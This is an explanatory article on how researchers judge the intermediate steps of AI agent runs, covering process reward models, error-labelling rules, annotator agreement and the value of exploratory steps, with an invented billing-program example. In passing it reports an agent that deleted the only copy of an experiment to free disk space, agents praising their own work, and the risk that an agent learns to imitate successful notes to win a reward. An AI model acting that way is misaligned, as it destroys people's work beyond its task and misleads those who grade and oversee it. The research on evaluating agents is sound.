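# Judging an AI agent's intermediate steps when their correctness only shows up later

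## What a step judge does and why the answer can come late

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or calling tools, and reading the results. One task can take dozens or hundreds of turns, and an early mistake can carry over into everything built on it. So the people who build and supervise agents often want a verdict on a particular turn as well as on the finished work, preferably before the agent is done. That verdict can be hard to give because the fact that would settle it may only turn up many turns later, or after the task has ended.

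### Steps, runs and outcome checks

A step is one turn of the agent, made up of its reasoning, its action and the result that comes back. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, write a step as $s_t = (\theta_t, a_t, o_t)$, for thought, action and observation, but they judge only the thought and the action, since the observation is the environment's response. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, leave the result out of the step. The distinction matters when, for example, an agent opens a good web address and gets an error page, because the step went badly even though the agent did nothing wrong.

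A run is the whole sequence of steps an agent takes on one task. Research papers mostly call it a trajectory, and engineers call it a transcript or a trace. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. If an agent finishes by saying it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

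An outcome check tests the finished task. For programming work, it is usually a set of software tests the agent cannot see, and for a research question it may be a reference answer. On Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks for agents, a run passes only if the machine's final state satisfies the tests, and intermediate steps earn no credit.

A step judge gives a verdict on a single step. The judge can be a second language model, a scorer trained for the purpose, or a person. *ReCast* (2026), a paper on tracing failures in agent systems to particular steps, prints an instruction for a language model acting as the judge. The judge receives the problem, the correct final answer and the conversation up to the current step. It must reply yes or no, with a reason, on whether the latest action "contains an error that could hinder the problem-solving process". The instruction also warns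 against being overly critical. If the judge answers no, it gets the next step as well, and this repeats until it answers yes. Even with the correct answer, the judge has to predict whether an error could hinder the agent later, because it can't see what the agent will do next.

Other judges return different kinds of output. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) ask the judge to label every turn as effective, neutral or harmful to the task. A trained scorer typically returns a number between 0 and 1. Research groups use different rules for assigning labels.

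Someone deciding at step 4 whether to let an agent carry on needs a judgment of the steps so far, because there is no finished product to grade. A passing outcome can also hide damage. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run passed its outcome check. Fan and colleagues note that an agent that has sent a wrong email cannot backtrack as it could in algebra. For comparing finished agents, grading the outcome seems largely right. Anthropic advises engineers not to check that an agent followed a prescribed sequence of actions, because agents regularly find valid routes that nobody anticipated, and says it is often better to grade the product than the path.

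### Who does the judging

Some step judges are members of the team they judge, which is a fairly common arrangement. In an engineering post on building long-running applications, Anthropic describes three agents that build a program together. A planner expands a short request into a full specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would and passes or fails each stage. The engineer behind the system separated writing from judging because agents tended to praise their own work, and kept the planner away from fine technical detail out of concern that an error in the specification would carry over into the code. The evaluator was a rather coarse step judge, since it judged a whole stage of work at a time and, in a later version, only the end product.

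Other judges are scorers that researchers build for training and selecting agents. There are two kinds, and most of the literature relies on the difference. An outcome reward model reads a finished run and predicts whether it satisfies the task. A process reward model scores the steps within it. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the simplest form of the second kind:

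$$r_t = \sigma(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t}))$$

Here $x$ is the task, $s_{1:t}$ is everything up to step $t$, $f_\theta$ is a neural network that outputs a raw score, and $\sigma$ maps that score to between 0 and 1. The network is trained on steps already labelled $y_t$ (1 for good, 0 for bad) by minimising $-y_t \log r_t - (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)$, a penalty that grows steeply as $r_t$ approaches the wrong label. Engineers then use the scores to rank several attempts at the same task and keep the best, to prune a search over possible next actions, or to reward an agent during training at every step, not only at the end.

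Training a process reward model requires deciding what the step label $y_t$ means, whereas an outcome reward model takes its labels from the outcome check. In mathematics, $y_t$ usually records whether the step is correct. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentPRM* that this doesn't work for agents, because their actions have no clear-cut correctness. An agent that clicks the wrong link on a website can press the back button, so it is not obvious that the click deserves a 0. They instead train their scorer on the expected chance of eventual success, so the label depends on what comes after the step.

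Some judges are people who read logs. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts go through the failed runs of agent teams. The experts named the agent responsible, the step where the error occurred and the reason, and said whether they were sure. This is slow work because, for example, if an agent searched the web and didn't find a needed fact, the reader has to visit the same sites to learn whether the fact was missing or the agent overlooked it. People also read logs to check the other judges. The engineer who built the team with the evaluator looked for places where the evaluator's verdict differed from his or her own, then rewrote its instructions.

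### A billing program that gets its dates wrong

An invented run makes the rest of the subject easier to follow. A Berlin shop's billing program puts the previous day's date on invoices for sales made shortly after midnight. A planner agent, a coder agent and a reviewer agent set out to fix it, working from a shared written plan.

1. The planner reads the ticket that describes the complaint.
2. The planner opens the log of the delivery service, a separate program that has nothing to do with invoices. The log lists the same sales with the right dates, so the stored times are sound, and the fault must lie in the way the billing program converts a stored time into a date.
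3. The planner writes into the shared plan that stored times are in UTC, the worldwide reference time, two hours behind Berlin in summer. In fact they are in local time.
4. The coder rewrites the conversion so that it adds two hours to every stored time before taking the date.
5. The coder writes tests for the new conversion.
6. The coder runs the tests, and they pass.
7. The reviewer compares the plan, the code and the test results, finds that they agree, and submits the repair. The hidden test fails.

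The original program subtracted two hours from times that needed no conversion, so a sale at 00:30 on 2 June became 22:30 on 1 June. The right fix was to delete the subtraction. The coder's version gives the 00:30 sale the right date, which resolves the complaint in the ticket. But it also moves a sale at 22:45 on 1 June to 00:45 on 2 June, and the hidden test includes a sale like that. The coder's own tests could not catch this error because they rely on the same claim in the plan as the code does, so they check for the date that the code produces.

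Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, call the place where a failure becomes visible the "symptom" and the earlier step that made it inevitable the "cause". In the billing run, the symptom is at step 7 and the cause is at step 3. Zhao and colleagues add a point in between, after which the run does not recover. They find it by looking back over the whole run, and they don't claim that recovery was impossible after it. The billing run passed that point at about step 4, when the coder began to build on the plan, and everything looked fine for three more steps.

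### Three questions about the same step

A judge has to choose a meaning of "right" before deciding whether a step in this run was right. The word has at least three possible meanings, and people who disagree about a step are often using different ones.

Whether a step was reasonable is a question about the agent's conduct, judged on the evidence available at the time. What happened afterwards has no bearing on it. Rahman and colleagues similarly label mistakes by what the agent knew at that point, not in hindsight. But hindsight is hard to keep out. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) defines outcome bias as rating a decision more favourably when it succeeded than when the same decision failed. In the classic experiment, reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and money gambles to people, told them the results,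 and had them rate the thinking behind each decision. A step judge who knows that the hidden test failed is in much the same position as the people in that experiment.

Did the step raise the chance of success? Now the future matters, or rather the range of possible futures. Shen and colleagues define the value of a point in a run as

$$V(h_t) = \Pr[Y = 1 \mid h_t, \pi, \text{budget } B - t]$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $\pi$ is the agent, $B$ is the number of steps it may take in all, and $Y = 1$ means that the finished task passes. The effect of step $t$ is then $V(h_t) - V(h_{t-1})$. In an environment that always responds to an action in the same way, this is the step's advantage: how much better or worse it was than what this agent does on average from that position. The value belongs to a particular agent. A coder that habitually looks at a few real records before writing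 code would recover from the planner's false note more often than one that trusts the plan, so the same note would do less harm in its team.

Zhang and colleagues use a thought experiment to test whether a step decided a run's result. They imagine replacing one mistaken action in a failed run with a correct one, leaving everything before it unchanged and letting everything after it proceed correctly. If the run would then have succeeded, the mistake was a decisive error. If a run contains several decisive errors, they hold the earliest one responsible. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) uses the same rule and calls the earliest such step the critical error step.

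Steps 2, 3 and 5 of the billing run each get a different set of answers.

| Step | Reasonable at the time? | Raised the chance of success? | Decided the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: planner opens the delivery log | Yes, though it looks like a detour | Yes | No |
| 3: planner records that times are in UTC | Arguably | No, it lowered the chance sharply | Yes |
| 5: coder writes tests | Yes | No, the chance stayed about where it was | No |

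At step 2 the planner did something useful, but the run still failed. A judge who works backwards from the failed test has no reason to credit the planner for that step. The definition of a decisive error doesn't help either, because it covers only mistakes.

Two careful judges could disagree about the entry "arguably" for step 3. The planner's guess was a good one, since many programs store times in UTC and nothing in the ticket or the delivery log contradicts it. But the planner wrote it as a fact, without opening a single stored record, in a document that the other two agents would treat as settled. A lenient judge would pass the step, while a strict one would mark an unverified claim. The other two columns leave much less room for disagreement, at least once the run is over.

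Step 5 shows how hindsight can mislead a judge. The coder wrote the right tests for the plan, but they gave no protection, so a judge who knows the result may be tempted to blame the coder. However, the coder could have tested the program on real sales whose dates the shop had confirmed, and one made after ten in the evening, like the sale at 22:45, would have exposed the false note. So a better step 5 might also have saved the run. The planner still takes the blame under the convention of blaming whoever made the earliest decisive error.

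The three questions also differ in when a judge can answer them. A judge can assess whether a step was reasonable as soon as the agent takes it, if the judge has the same evidence as the agent. At that moment, the judge can only forecast the step's effect on the chance of success. The most direct way to measure that effect is to let the agent continue from that point many times and count the successes. The judge can't know whether the step decided the result until the run has finished and failed. Much of the delay comes from asking the second or third question when the judge can only answer the first.

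### Where the difficulties sit in the example

Step 2 is hard to judge because it is exploration that looks wasteful. The ticket concerns invoices, but the planner opens a delivery log, and a judge who sees only that will probably call it a distraction. Xi and colleagues give the example of an agent that may have to leave a web page and log in before it can post a comment there, which temporarily takes it away from its target. The need to log in is predictable, whereas the planner in the billing run could not know what the delivery log would contain until it opened it.

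Step 3 looks plausible but makes the task fail. It produces no error message, it resembles what a competent engineer would assume, and the steps built on it show no problems. The same judge is likely to be too harsh on step 2 and too lenient on step 3, so it is hard to fix both errors by telling it to be stricter or more lenient overall.

The third difficulty is context that the judge lacks, and it affects nearly every step of the run. Some of the missing context is in the log, but the judge did not receive it. *trajectory-judge* (2026) contrasts a judge that gets only the goal and the agent's final answer with one that gets every thought, tool call and observation. To a judge that sees only the coder's turns at step 5, the note about UTC looks like part of the assignment, because nothing in those turns shows that the planner made it up two steps earlier. The rest of the missing context is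 not in the log at all. The time zone of the stored times is a fact about the shop's database, which no agent on the team ever looked at. Even a judge with the complete log of all seven steps could not tell from it that the note was false. It could only notice that nothing in the log supports the note.

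## Choosing the standard a step is judged by

The rule a judge applies determines whether the planner's unsupported note at step 3 of the billing run counts as a mistake. Research groups have had to write down such rules because they ask people to label the steps of agent runs by hand, then grade automatic judges against those labels. Four published rules cover most of the choices. They give roughly the same verdict on step 2 of the billing run and different verdicts on almost everything after it.

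### Scoring each step by its effect on progress

In AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues give a step +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, and −1 if it is incorrect or counterproductive. Visiting a valid web address that returns an error earns a 0. Misreading a tool's output or repeating a failed action unchanged earns a −1. They added the 0 because agents often have to discover the constraints of their environment by trial.

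Step 2 is exploration, but it probably gets +1 under these criteria, because +1 also covers information that meaningfully reduces uncertainty about the task. The delivery log showed that the stored times were sound. If the log had been empty, the same decision would have gotten a 0. So the label depends partly on what the log contained, which the planner did not control.

Once a step gets −1, every later step that depends on it gets −1 too, until the agent explicitly corrects the error or moves on to a part of the task that doesn't depend on it. The coder's steps 4 to 6 all rest on the false note, so they all get −1, including the sensible decision to write tests. This rule saves annotators from deciding whether good work on a false premise counts as good, and it stops a run from getting credit for building on a mistake. However, it can also favour agents that give up early. Of the five models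 whose runs Fan and colleagues labelled, Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks, which left fewer later steps for its errors to affect. Partly for this reason, Fan and colleagues also score judges on whether they find the first −1 in a run.

Hindsight can affect a score even when the instructions try to exclude it. Fan and colleagues tell language-model judges to use only the information available up to each step, but also let them give a 0 to an incorrect statement that nothing later relies on. When the agent makes the statement, nobody can know whether anything later will rely on it. If the coder had ignored the plan and looked in the database, the planner's note could have received a 0, although the planner would have done the same thing.

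The dataset contains 1,000 runs and 8,509 labelled steps. Five models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, each attempted the same 200 tasks, 50 from each of four existing collections. HotpotQA asks questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and GAIA asks research questions that need web searches and file reading. BFCL tests the use of software tools over several turns, and τ²-Bench simulates customer-service conversations in which the agent must follow a company's policies. The runs are fairly short, with failed ones averaging about 5 steps on HotpotQA and 16 on τ²-Bench. Successful runs also contain errors. Depending on the collection, 4% to 14% of their steps are labelled −1, compared with 32% to 65% in failed runs. Only roughly 3% to 10% of steps are labelled 0.

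### Wrong on the evidence at the time

Rahman and colleagues label steps in their benchmark TRAVERSE as correct or incorrect. A step is an error if it is a decision that changes something rather than just reading the environment, is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, and sends the task away from any path that could still solve it. The earliest such step is the run's first mistake.

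Step 2 cannot be an error under this rule, because the planner only read a file. The rule is very lenient about exploration. Taken literally, it would let an agent read irrelevant files for forty steps without making an error. Step 3 does change something, because the planner wrote a note in the shared plan. It is arguable whether the note was wrong on the evidence, but Rahman and colleagues' list of failure types includes assuming the state of the environment without checking it, so one of their annotators would probably have called the note an error.

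The condition that an error must close off every path to a solution causes more trouble. Taken literally, it means that no run containing an error could succeed, yet Rahman and colleagues also write that a run can succeed despite an error if a later step offsets it. They count 343 such runs among the 2,518 they analysed, and in software engineering these make up 44% of solved runs. So the annotators cannot have applied the condition literally. It also fits poorly with the ban on hindsight, because the agent usually cannot tell from its evidence whether any path remains open.

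Rahman and colleagues give language-model judges less strict instructions, which define an error as a step that takes the task in the wrong direction and either contributes to a wrong outcome or stops the agent from solving the task. That definition also doesn't quite fit, because a solved run has no wrong outcome to contribute to. The reading that best fits their data counts a step as an error if it puts the run on a course that will fail unless the agent later undoes it. Step 3 is an error under that reading but not under the literal one, because the coder could still have opened a stored record and found out the truth.

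Under this rule, annotators can also conclude that a run had no first mistake. In 588 of the runs (23%), the agent failed the task, but annotators could not mark any single step as the place where it went wrong.

### The decisive error

For their dataset Who&When, Zhang and colleagues turned the thought experiment about decisive errors into a formula. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if run $\tau$ fails and $0$ if it succeeds. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run that results from replacing agent $i$'s mistaken action at step $t$ with a correct one. Then

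$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = Z(\tau)\,\bigl(1 - Z(\tau^{(i,t)})\bigr)$$

This indicator is 1 only if the original run fails and the corrected one succeeds. The responsible agent and step are the earliest pair for which it is 1:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\,:\,\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1} t$$

In the billing run, correcting the planner's note at step 3 leads the coder to delete the subtraction, and the hidden test passes. If the coder's decision at step 4 to trust the plan also counts as a mistake, correcting it would have saved the run too. Both steps are then candidates, and step 3 is the earlier one.

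Whether a mistake counts as decisive depends on which later actions change when it is corrected. Zhang and colleagues say that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that means every later action becomes correct, the definition no longer separates serious mistakes from harmless ones. Suppose the planner had also copied the ticket number wrongly at step 1. If correcting the number also made every later action correct, the run would succeed, and the wrong ticket number would count as the decisive error. Zhang and colleagues can't intend this, since they say that not every mistake in a failed run leads to the failure. The definition works better if a correction changes only the later actions that follow from it. With the ticket number fixed, the planner would still write the false note, and the run would still fail.

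*TrajAudit* (2026), which looks for the earliest decisive error in coding agents' runs, includes a partial test of this kind. The researchers corrected the step annotators had chosen and let the agent resume from there under the same settings. They say the result supports the claim that the step lies on a causal path to the failure but doesn't prove it was the only cause.

The labels in Who&When may not always follow the formula. Zhang and colleagues' guidelines tell annotators to choose the responsible agent before choosing a step and, if several agents made mistakes, to pick the one whose mistake was most serious. An annotator who thought the reviewer had failed at its only job could therefore mark step 7, which the formula would never select while step 3 is a candidate. The guidelines also tell annotators to name an agent even if none made an obvious mistake, so every failed run in the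 dataset is labeled with a responsible agent.

### When a checker should have caught it

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat a run as recoverable after a mistake if a later agent has an explicit duty to catch and correct it. If that agent misses the mistake, they blame the step where it does so. In their example, one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to notice two steps later, so they blame the verifier's step. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, applies this rule to 220 failed runs from three systems: one that assembles a new team for each task, one with a fixed team under a coordinator, and a single agent whose planning and tool-use parts count as separate components.

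Their formal definition picks out the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If $\mathcal{F}(\tau_{\le t})$ is the set of all the ways the system could validly carry on after step $t$, then

$$t^* = \min\{\, t : Z(\tau') = 1 \text{ for every } \tau' \in \mathcal{F}(\tau_{\le t}) \,\}$$

Both versions give step 7 of the billing run, because checking the repair was the reviewer's job and any agent could have opened a stored record before the reviewer submitted the repair. They would differ if the reviewer's instructions had covered only whether the plan, the code and the tests agreed with one another. The reviewer would then have done its job, and the blame would presumably go back to the planner, while the formula would still give step 7.

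Taken literally, the formula marks the last step as decisive in almost any run where the agent did nothing irreversible, since a language model could in principle always change course. But in two of the three systems Chen and colleagues labeled, the decisive steps cluster near the start, around the initial planning. Their annotators seem to have asked whether anyone was likely to rescue the run, which is a more useful but more subjective question.

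### The four rules on one run

The table includes step 7, because that is where the rule about missed checks puts the blame.

| Step | Effect on progress | Wrong on the evidence | Decisive error | Missed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: planner opens the delivery log | +1 | Correct, since it only reads | No | No |
| 3: planner records that times are in UTC | −1 | First mistake, if an unchecked claim counts | Yes | No, the reviewer could still catch it |
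| 4: coder rewrites the conversion | −1, inherited | Arguable | No, step 3 is earlier | No |
| 5: coder writes tests | −1, inherited | Correct | No | No |
| 6: coder runs the tests | −1, inherited | Correct, since it only reads | No | No |
| 7: reviewer submits the repair | −1, inherited | Arguable | No, step 3 is earlier | Yes |

### How far people agree

Raw agreement between two annotators can be misleading. If two people each call 90% of steps correct at random, without reading them, they will still agree on 82% of the steps (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

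$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels on which the two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Kappa is 1 when they agree on every label and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts.

Two experts independently labelled each run in AgentProcessBench and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. Those figures imply that chance agreement was about 53%, which is plausible when more than half of all steps are labelled +1.

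However, the experts could see official solutions and suggested labels from three language models, and two people who read the same suggestions may agree because of them. So Fan and colleagues had a separate group relabel 100 randomly chosen runs without the suggestions, and the new labels matched the old ones on 84.06% of steps. They conclude that the suggestions mostly made the work easier and did not introduce much bias. The final human labels also matched the three models on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, which supports their conclusion. Still, if chance agreement stayed the same, 84% corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.66. The 84% figure also seems a fairer human benchmark than 89% for a judge graded against these labels, and the best judge they tested reached 81.6%.

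In TRAVERSE, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one. A third annotator settled the disagreements on all but a few runs, which Rahman and colleagues discarded.

In Zhang and colleagues' Who&When, three experts divided 184 failure logs between them, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed the doubtful labels until all three agreed, and checked each other's work. The labelling took them 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, about 84 in all, or roughly 27 minutes per log. The discussion probably improved the labels, but it doesn't show whether three other experts would have chosen the same ones.

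On TraceElephant, agreement before discussion, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step. Alpha is similar to kappa but also works with more than two annotators. The figure for steps might be lower because this rule requires annotators to judge both duties and chances of recovery. But each group labelled different runs with different annotators, so the numbers can't be used to rank the rules.

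The length and kind of run seem to matter at least as much. In *TRAJDEBUG*, three annotators looked for the same sort of critical step in two collections. Their multi-annotator kappa was 0.91 on τ²-Bench conversations and 0.674 on longer runs with more code. Even the lower figure overstates their agreement, since it covers only the 86 runs on which at least two of the three had agreed.

Annotators for *LongRCA Bench* (2026), who labelled failures in long runs, chose the same step in only 40.3% of 310 pairs of independent labels. The two labels were within five steps of each other in only 50.3% of pairs, and more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Those distant pairs make up nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, and in them the annotators probably had different explanations of the failure. They agreed on the responsible role more often, 66.1% of the time. Annotators for *CUADebug* (2026), a benchmark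 of agents that operate a computer's screen, looked for the earliest causal mistake and agreed on the exact step in 85.8% of cases before discussion. On a long run, then, a judge's choice of a single step is less reliable than its verdict about which agent was responsible, and it makes sense to ask the judge for its reasons as well.

### Matching the rule to the job

The decisive error is a good default for debugging. A developer wants to know what change would have made the run pass, and can check the answer by correcting the step and running the agent again. But this standard always favours the earliest candidate. In the billing team, the developer would tell the planner to verify its claims and might never notice that the reviewer only compares documents that share the same false premise. The rule about missed checks would reveal this flaw, and a better reviewer would also catch other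 planners' mistakes. Where a team has dedicated checkers, the developer should probably record both the decisive error and the missed check.

Training needs labels on many steps. Marking only the decisive error gives at most one label for each failed run and none for a successful one, so the +1, 0 and −1 labels suit training better. They can credit the planner for step 2 even though the run failed, and they can mark errors in runs that succeeded. But the inherited −1 labels may discourage good steps. For example, a coder that gets −1 for writing tests at step 5 may learn to write fewer tests, even though the fault was in the plan.

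The evidence on inherited labels comes from choosing between finished attempts, which is a different job from training the coder. Fan and colleagues had judges label the steps of eight attempts at each GAIA question and used the labels to help pick one attempt. When each step was judged on its own, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the judge and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. With the weaker DeepSeek-V3.2, it rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. The percentages fit a set of 53 questions, so the differences would be seven, three and two questions, and only the first is very informative. Inherited labels make sense here because an attempt that spends ten steps building on a false note is a worse attempt. For training the coder, it seems safer to keep the −1 at step 3 and leave out the −1s that follow from it.

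During a run, a reviewer can use the first part of Rahman and colleagues' rule, which is to check whether the agent is committing to something and whether the evidence it has supports that. At step 3 the agent is committing to something its evidence doesn't support, so the reviewer can ask the planner to open one stored record before the coder starts work, without knowing that the note is false. A live reviewer can't use the decisive error, because identifying it requires the final result, or the rule about missed checks, because it applies only after a check has failed.

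Live review also needs to consider harm, because all four rules judge steps mainly by how they affect the task. An agent that deletes someone's only copy of an experiment and then finishes its task has made no decisive error, since the run didn't fail. When Rahman and colleagues searched their runs separately for unsafe actions, they found 65, and the ordinary step labels had marked 54% of them as correct. A live reviewer should therefore hold back any action that nobody could undo and that the task doesn't require.

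## Judging exploratory steps that look wasteful

An agent that holds off from an irreversible action should often gather more information first. It may then read files, search the web or run diagnostics for many steps without visible progress on the task. Some of those steps waste its budget and others are the best it could have taken, and a judge who looks only at progress can't tell them apart.

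### What a look is worth

Decision analysts define the value of information as how much it improves the decision that follows. Suppose a program has a bug with two possible causes, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The agent can submit only one fix, and a fix for the wrong cause fails, so if it guesses A, it succeeds 60% of the time. Now suppose it can first run a diagnostic that identifies the true cause 90% of the time, whichever cause that is. If the agent fixes the cause the diagnostic identifies, it succeeds 90% of the time, a gain of 30 percentage points before accounting for the resources the diagnostic uses.

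| Diagnostic names | How often | Success if the agent fixes A anyway | Success if the agent follows the diagnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 93% | 93% |
| B | 42% | 14% | 86% |

The diagnostic names A in 58% of runs (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). In those runs the agent submits the same fix it would have submitted without the diagnostic, so the step looks redundant in the log. The whole gain comes from the other 42% of runs, where the agent switches to B and its chance of success rises from 14% to 86% (0.42 × 0.71 ≈ 0.30). Running the diagnostic was the better decision even in runs where it named A and a judge could correctly say that it changed nothing.

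The general formula is

$$\text{VOI} = \sum_r \Pr(r)\,\max_a \Pr(\text{success} \mid a, r) \;-\; \max_a \Pr(\text{success} \mid a)$$

where $r$ ranges over the possible results of the look and $a$ over the fixes the agent could submit. The value is zero if the same fix is at least as good as any other after every result. That happens with a diagnostic that is only 60% accurate. If it names B, the two causes are equally likely, so the agent has no reason to switch, and it succeeds 60% of the time with or without the diagnostic. The agent's prior confidence matters as well. If it had been 90% sure of A from the start, even the 90% accurate diagnostic would have added nothing.

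The value of a diagnostic depends on what happens after a wrong guess. Suppose the agent can submit a fix, see that it failed and then try the other one. Guessing A first then always succeeds in the end and takes 1.4 attempts on average. Running the 90% diagnostic first reduces that to 1.1, so the diagnostic is worth running only if it takes less than 0.3 times the effort of an attempt. A judge therefore needs to know whether the agent would notice a wrong attempt and be able to undo it. In the billing run it would not have noticed, because the coder's tests repeated the planner's mistake. Even if the planner was 80% sure that the stored times were in UTC, opening one stored record would have raised its chance of being right by about 20 points.

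To credit the diagnostic properly, the judge has to compare the agent's chance of success when it runs the diagnostic (90%) with its chance when it doesn't (60%), averaging over the results the diagnostic might have produced. Scoring the diagnostic by how much the chance of success changed from before the step to after it doesn't work. If the agent always runs the diagnostic, its chance is already 90% beforehand. The chance rises to 93% when the diagnostic points to A and falls to 86% when it points to B, so the step loses points in exactly the runs where it changed the agent's mind.

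Some detours are useful even if they gather no information. In Xi and colleagues' login example, the agent may learn nothing from logging in, but it can't post its comment otherwise. A scorer that measured how close the agent was to the target page would penalize the login. Xi and colleagues instead train their scorer on the chance of eventual success, which logging in doesn't reduce. Such detours are fairly easy to judge, because the judge only has to check whether the agent could have taken the next step without them.

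### How judges label neutral steps

Judges have more trouble with neutral steps, labelled 0, than with good (+1) or bad (−1) ones. Fan and colleagues found this by using confusion matrices to compare people's labels with those of the strongest proprietary judge, Gemini 3 Flash, and the strongest open one, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Both judges used +1 too often, Qwen more so, and when they got a neutral step wrong, they often labelled it +1.

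Fan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the ambiguity of neutral steps. Whether such a step was useful often becomes clear only later, when the agent uses or ignores the evidence it found, or when it turns out that another action would have worked just as well. A judge that follows their rule against hindsight has to forecast how useful the step will be, but Fan and colleagues grade the forecast against labels from people who had the complete run. Some of the errors on neutral steps may therefore be reasonable forecasts that turned out wrong.

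Fan and colleagues also report that judges struggle to tell neutral steps from incorrect ones, which has different consequences from calling neutral steps good. If a judge calls a pointless search +1, the waste goes unpenalised, but if it calls a reasonable search −1, the agent may learn not to search. Fan and colleagues' list of common judging errors suggests that judges make both kinds of mistake. One entry is overthinking, where the judge invents a constraint and marks a correct step as wrong. Another is the boundary of exploration, where the same behaviour can deserve any of the three labels. Suppose an agent reads a company's annual reports one by one to find where a product is mentioned. If the question asks for the earliest mention, reading every report is essential and deserves +1. If any mention would do, reading on after finding one is probably a −1. Looking for a report that turns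 out to be missing from the company's website would be a 0.

Overall accuracy barely reflects how well a judge handles neutral steps. Fan and colleagues' published shares and run lengths imply that only about 5% of steps are neutral, so a judge could misjudge all of them and still score about 95%. Anyone choosing a judge for an agent that explores a lot should check the judge's accuracy on neutral steps separately.

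### Penalties that made an agent worse

Mistakes in judging exploration matter most during training, because the agent adapts to them. *KnowCoder-A1* (October 2025) gives a fairly clean example. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a small model to answer questions from a knowledge base, a database that stores facts as links between entities. The agent can search for entity types, look up an entity's links, and run a formal query. In the main version, the reward depends only on the final answer and whether the agent presents it in the required format.

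They then added penalties for two kinds of step that look plainly bad. One was a tool call that used a relation or type absent from all earlier results, which they counted as a hallucination. The other was a query that timed out after 300 seconds. Each occurrence reduced the reward by 0.2, up to a total of 0.5, and a perfect answer earned 1. Training had two phases, the first lenient about incomplete answers and the second stricter. One variant used the penalties in both phases, and another only in the second. The scores below are F1, which measures the overlap between the agent's answers and the correct ones, on three question sets.

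| Penalties during training | WebQSP | CWQ | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 68.3 | 80.5 |
| Second phase only | 73.3 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
| Both phases | 71.5 | 64.9 | 73.0 |

The penalties lowered the score on every set, and using them from the start was worse than adding them later. Chen and colleagues suggest that the penalties punished exploratory runs that could still have reached the right answer. This explanation fits the task, because an agent that guesses the name of a relation and gets an error message or an empty result learns something from a single query. With the penalties, a run that found the full answer after three such guesses would receive only about half the reward of a run that found it directly. The number of invalid tool calls fell during training even without a penalty, so the agent was learning to avoid useless calls anyway.

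The damage may have come from penalties that were too large, since Chen and colleagues try only one size. They also give only one score for each setting, so a difference as small as 0.3 points on CWQ means little. The penalties came from fixed rules that could not distinguish a sensible guess from a careless one, so the experiment is better evidence against punishing types of step than against judging steps at all. It also relies on final answers that a program can check. Training on the outcome alone is less attractive when nobody can check it reliably.

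### Three ways to reward exploration

Some researchers have tried to reward good exploration instead of punishing bad steps. In May 2026, Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, proposed a reward for agents that operate phones and computers, shop online and carry out household tasks in a text game. At each step the agent writes down what it wants to find out and keeps notes on what it has seen. The exploration part of its reward is

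$$R_{\text{explore}} = \max\{\, q(e, m \mid s),\ \gamma^2\, q(e, [m, s'] \mid s)\,\}$$

where $s$ is the current situation, $e$ is the plan for what to find out, $m$ is the notes and $s'$ is what the step revealed. The function $q$ is a trained model's estimate of how typical such a plan and notes are of runs that succeed from this point. The first term scores the notes as they stand, and the second scores them with the new finding added. The factor $\gamma$, typically a little below 1, appears squared because the agent needs one step to see the new thing and another to use it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a finding has to raise the estimate by about 23% before it earns anything extra.

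Hua and colleagues' first table shows that more exploration does not always help. When they simply instructed agents to try alternatives in unfamiliar situations, success on a set of Android phone tasks fell in 8 of 12 combinations of model size and training method. With their full training procedure, the largest model succeeded on 82.1% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% for the best of four other training methods on a model of the same size. Part of the difference comes from which actions they compare. This kind of training reinforces an action if it scores better than others in its group, and an exploratory action nearly always scores worse than the final action it made possible. Hua and colleagues therefore compare an action only with others taken in the same situation after the same number of earlier visits. Without this grouping, agents explored more at first and then almost stopped,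 and their performance collapsed.

This reward can go wrong in at least three ways. Because it takes the larger of two numbers, a look that turns up nothing scores the same as no look, so the formula does not discourage pointless looking. Hua and colleagues report too much exploration when $\gamma$ is too high. The estimate is also higher for notes that resemble those of past successes, so it may undervalue an unusual discovery that solves an unusual problem. Finally, the agent writes the notes, so it could learn to imitate the notes from successful runs. The separate reward for completing the task should limit this, but only if the completion check is sound.

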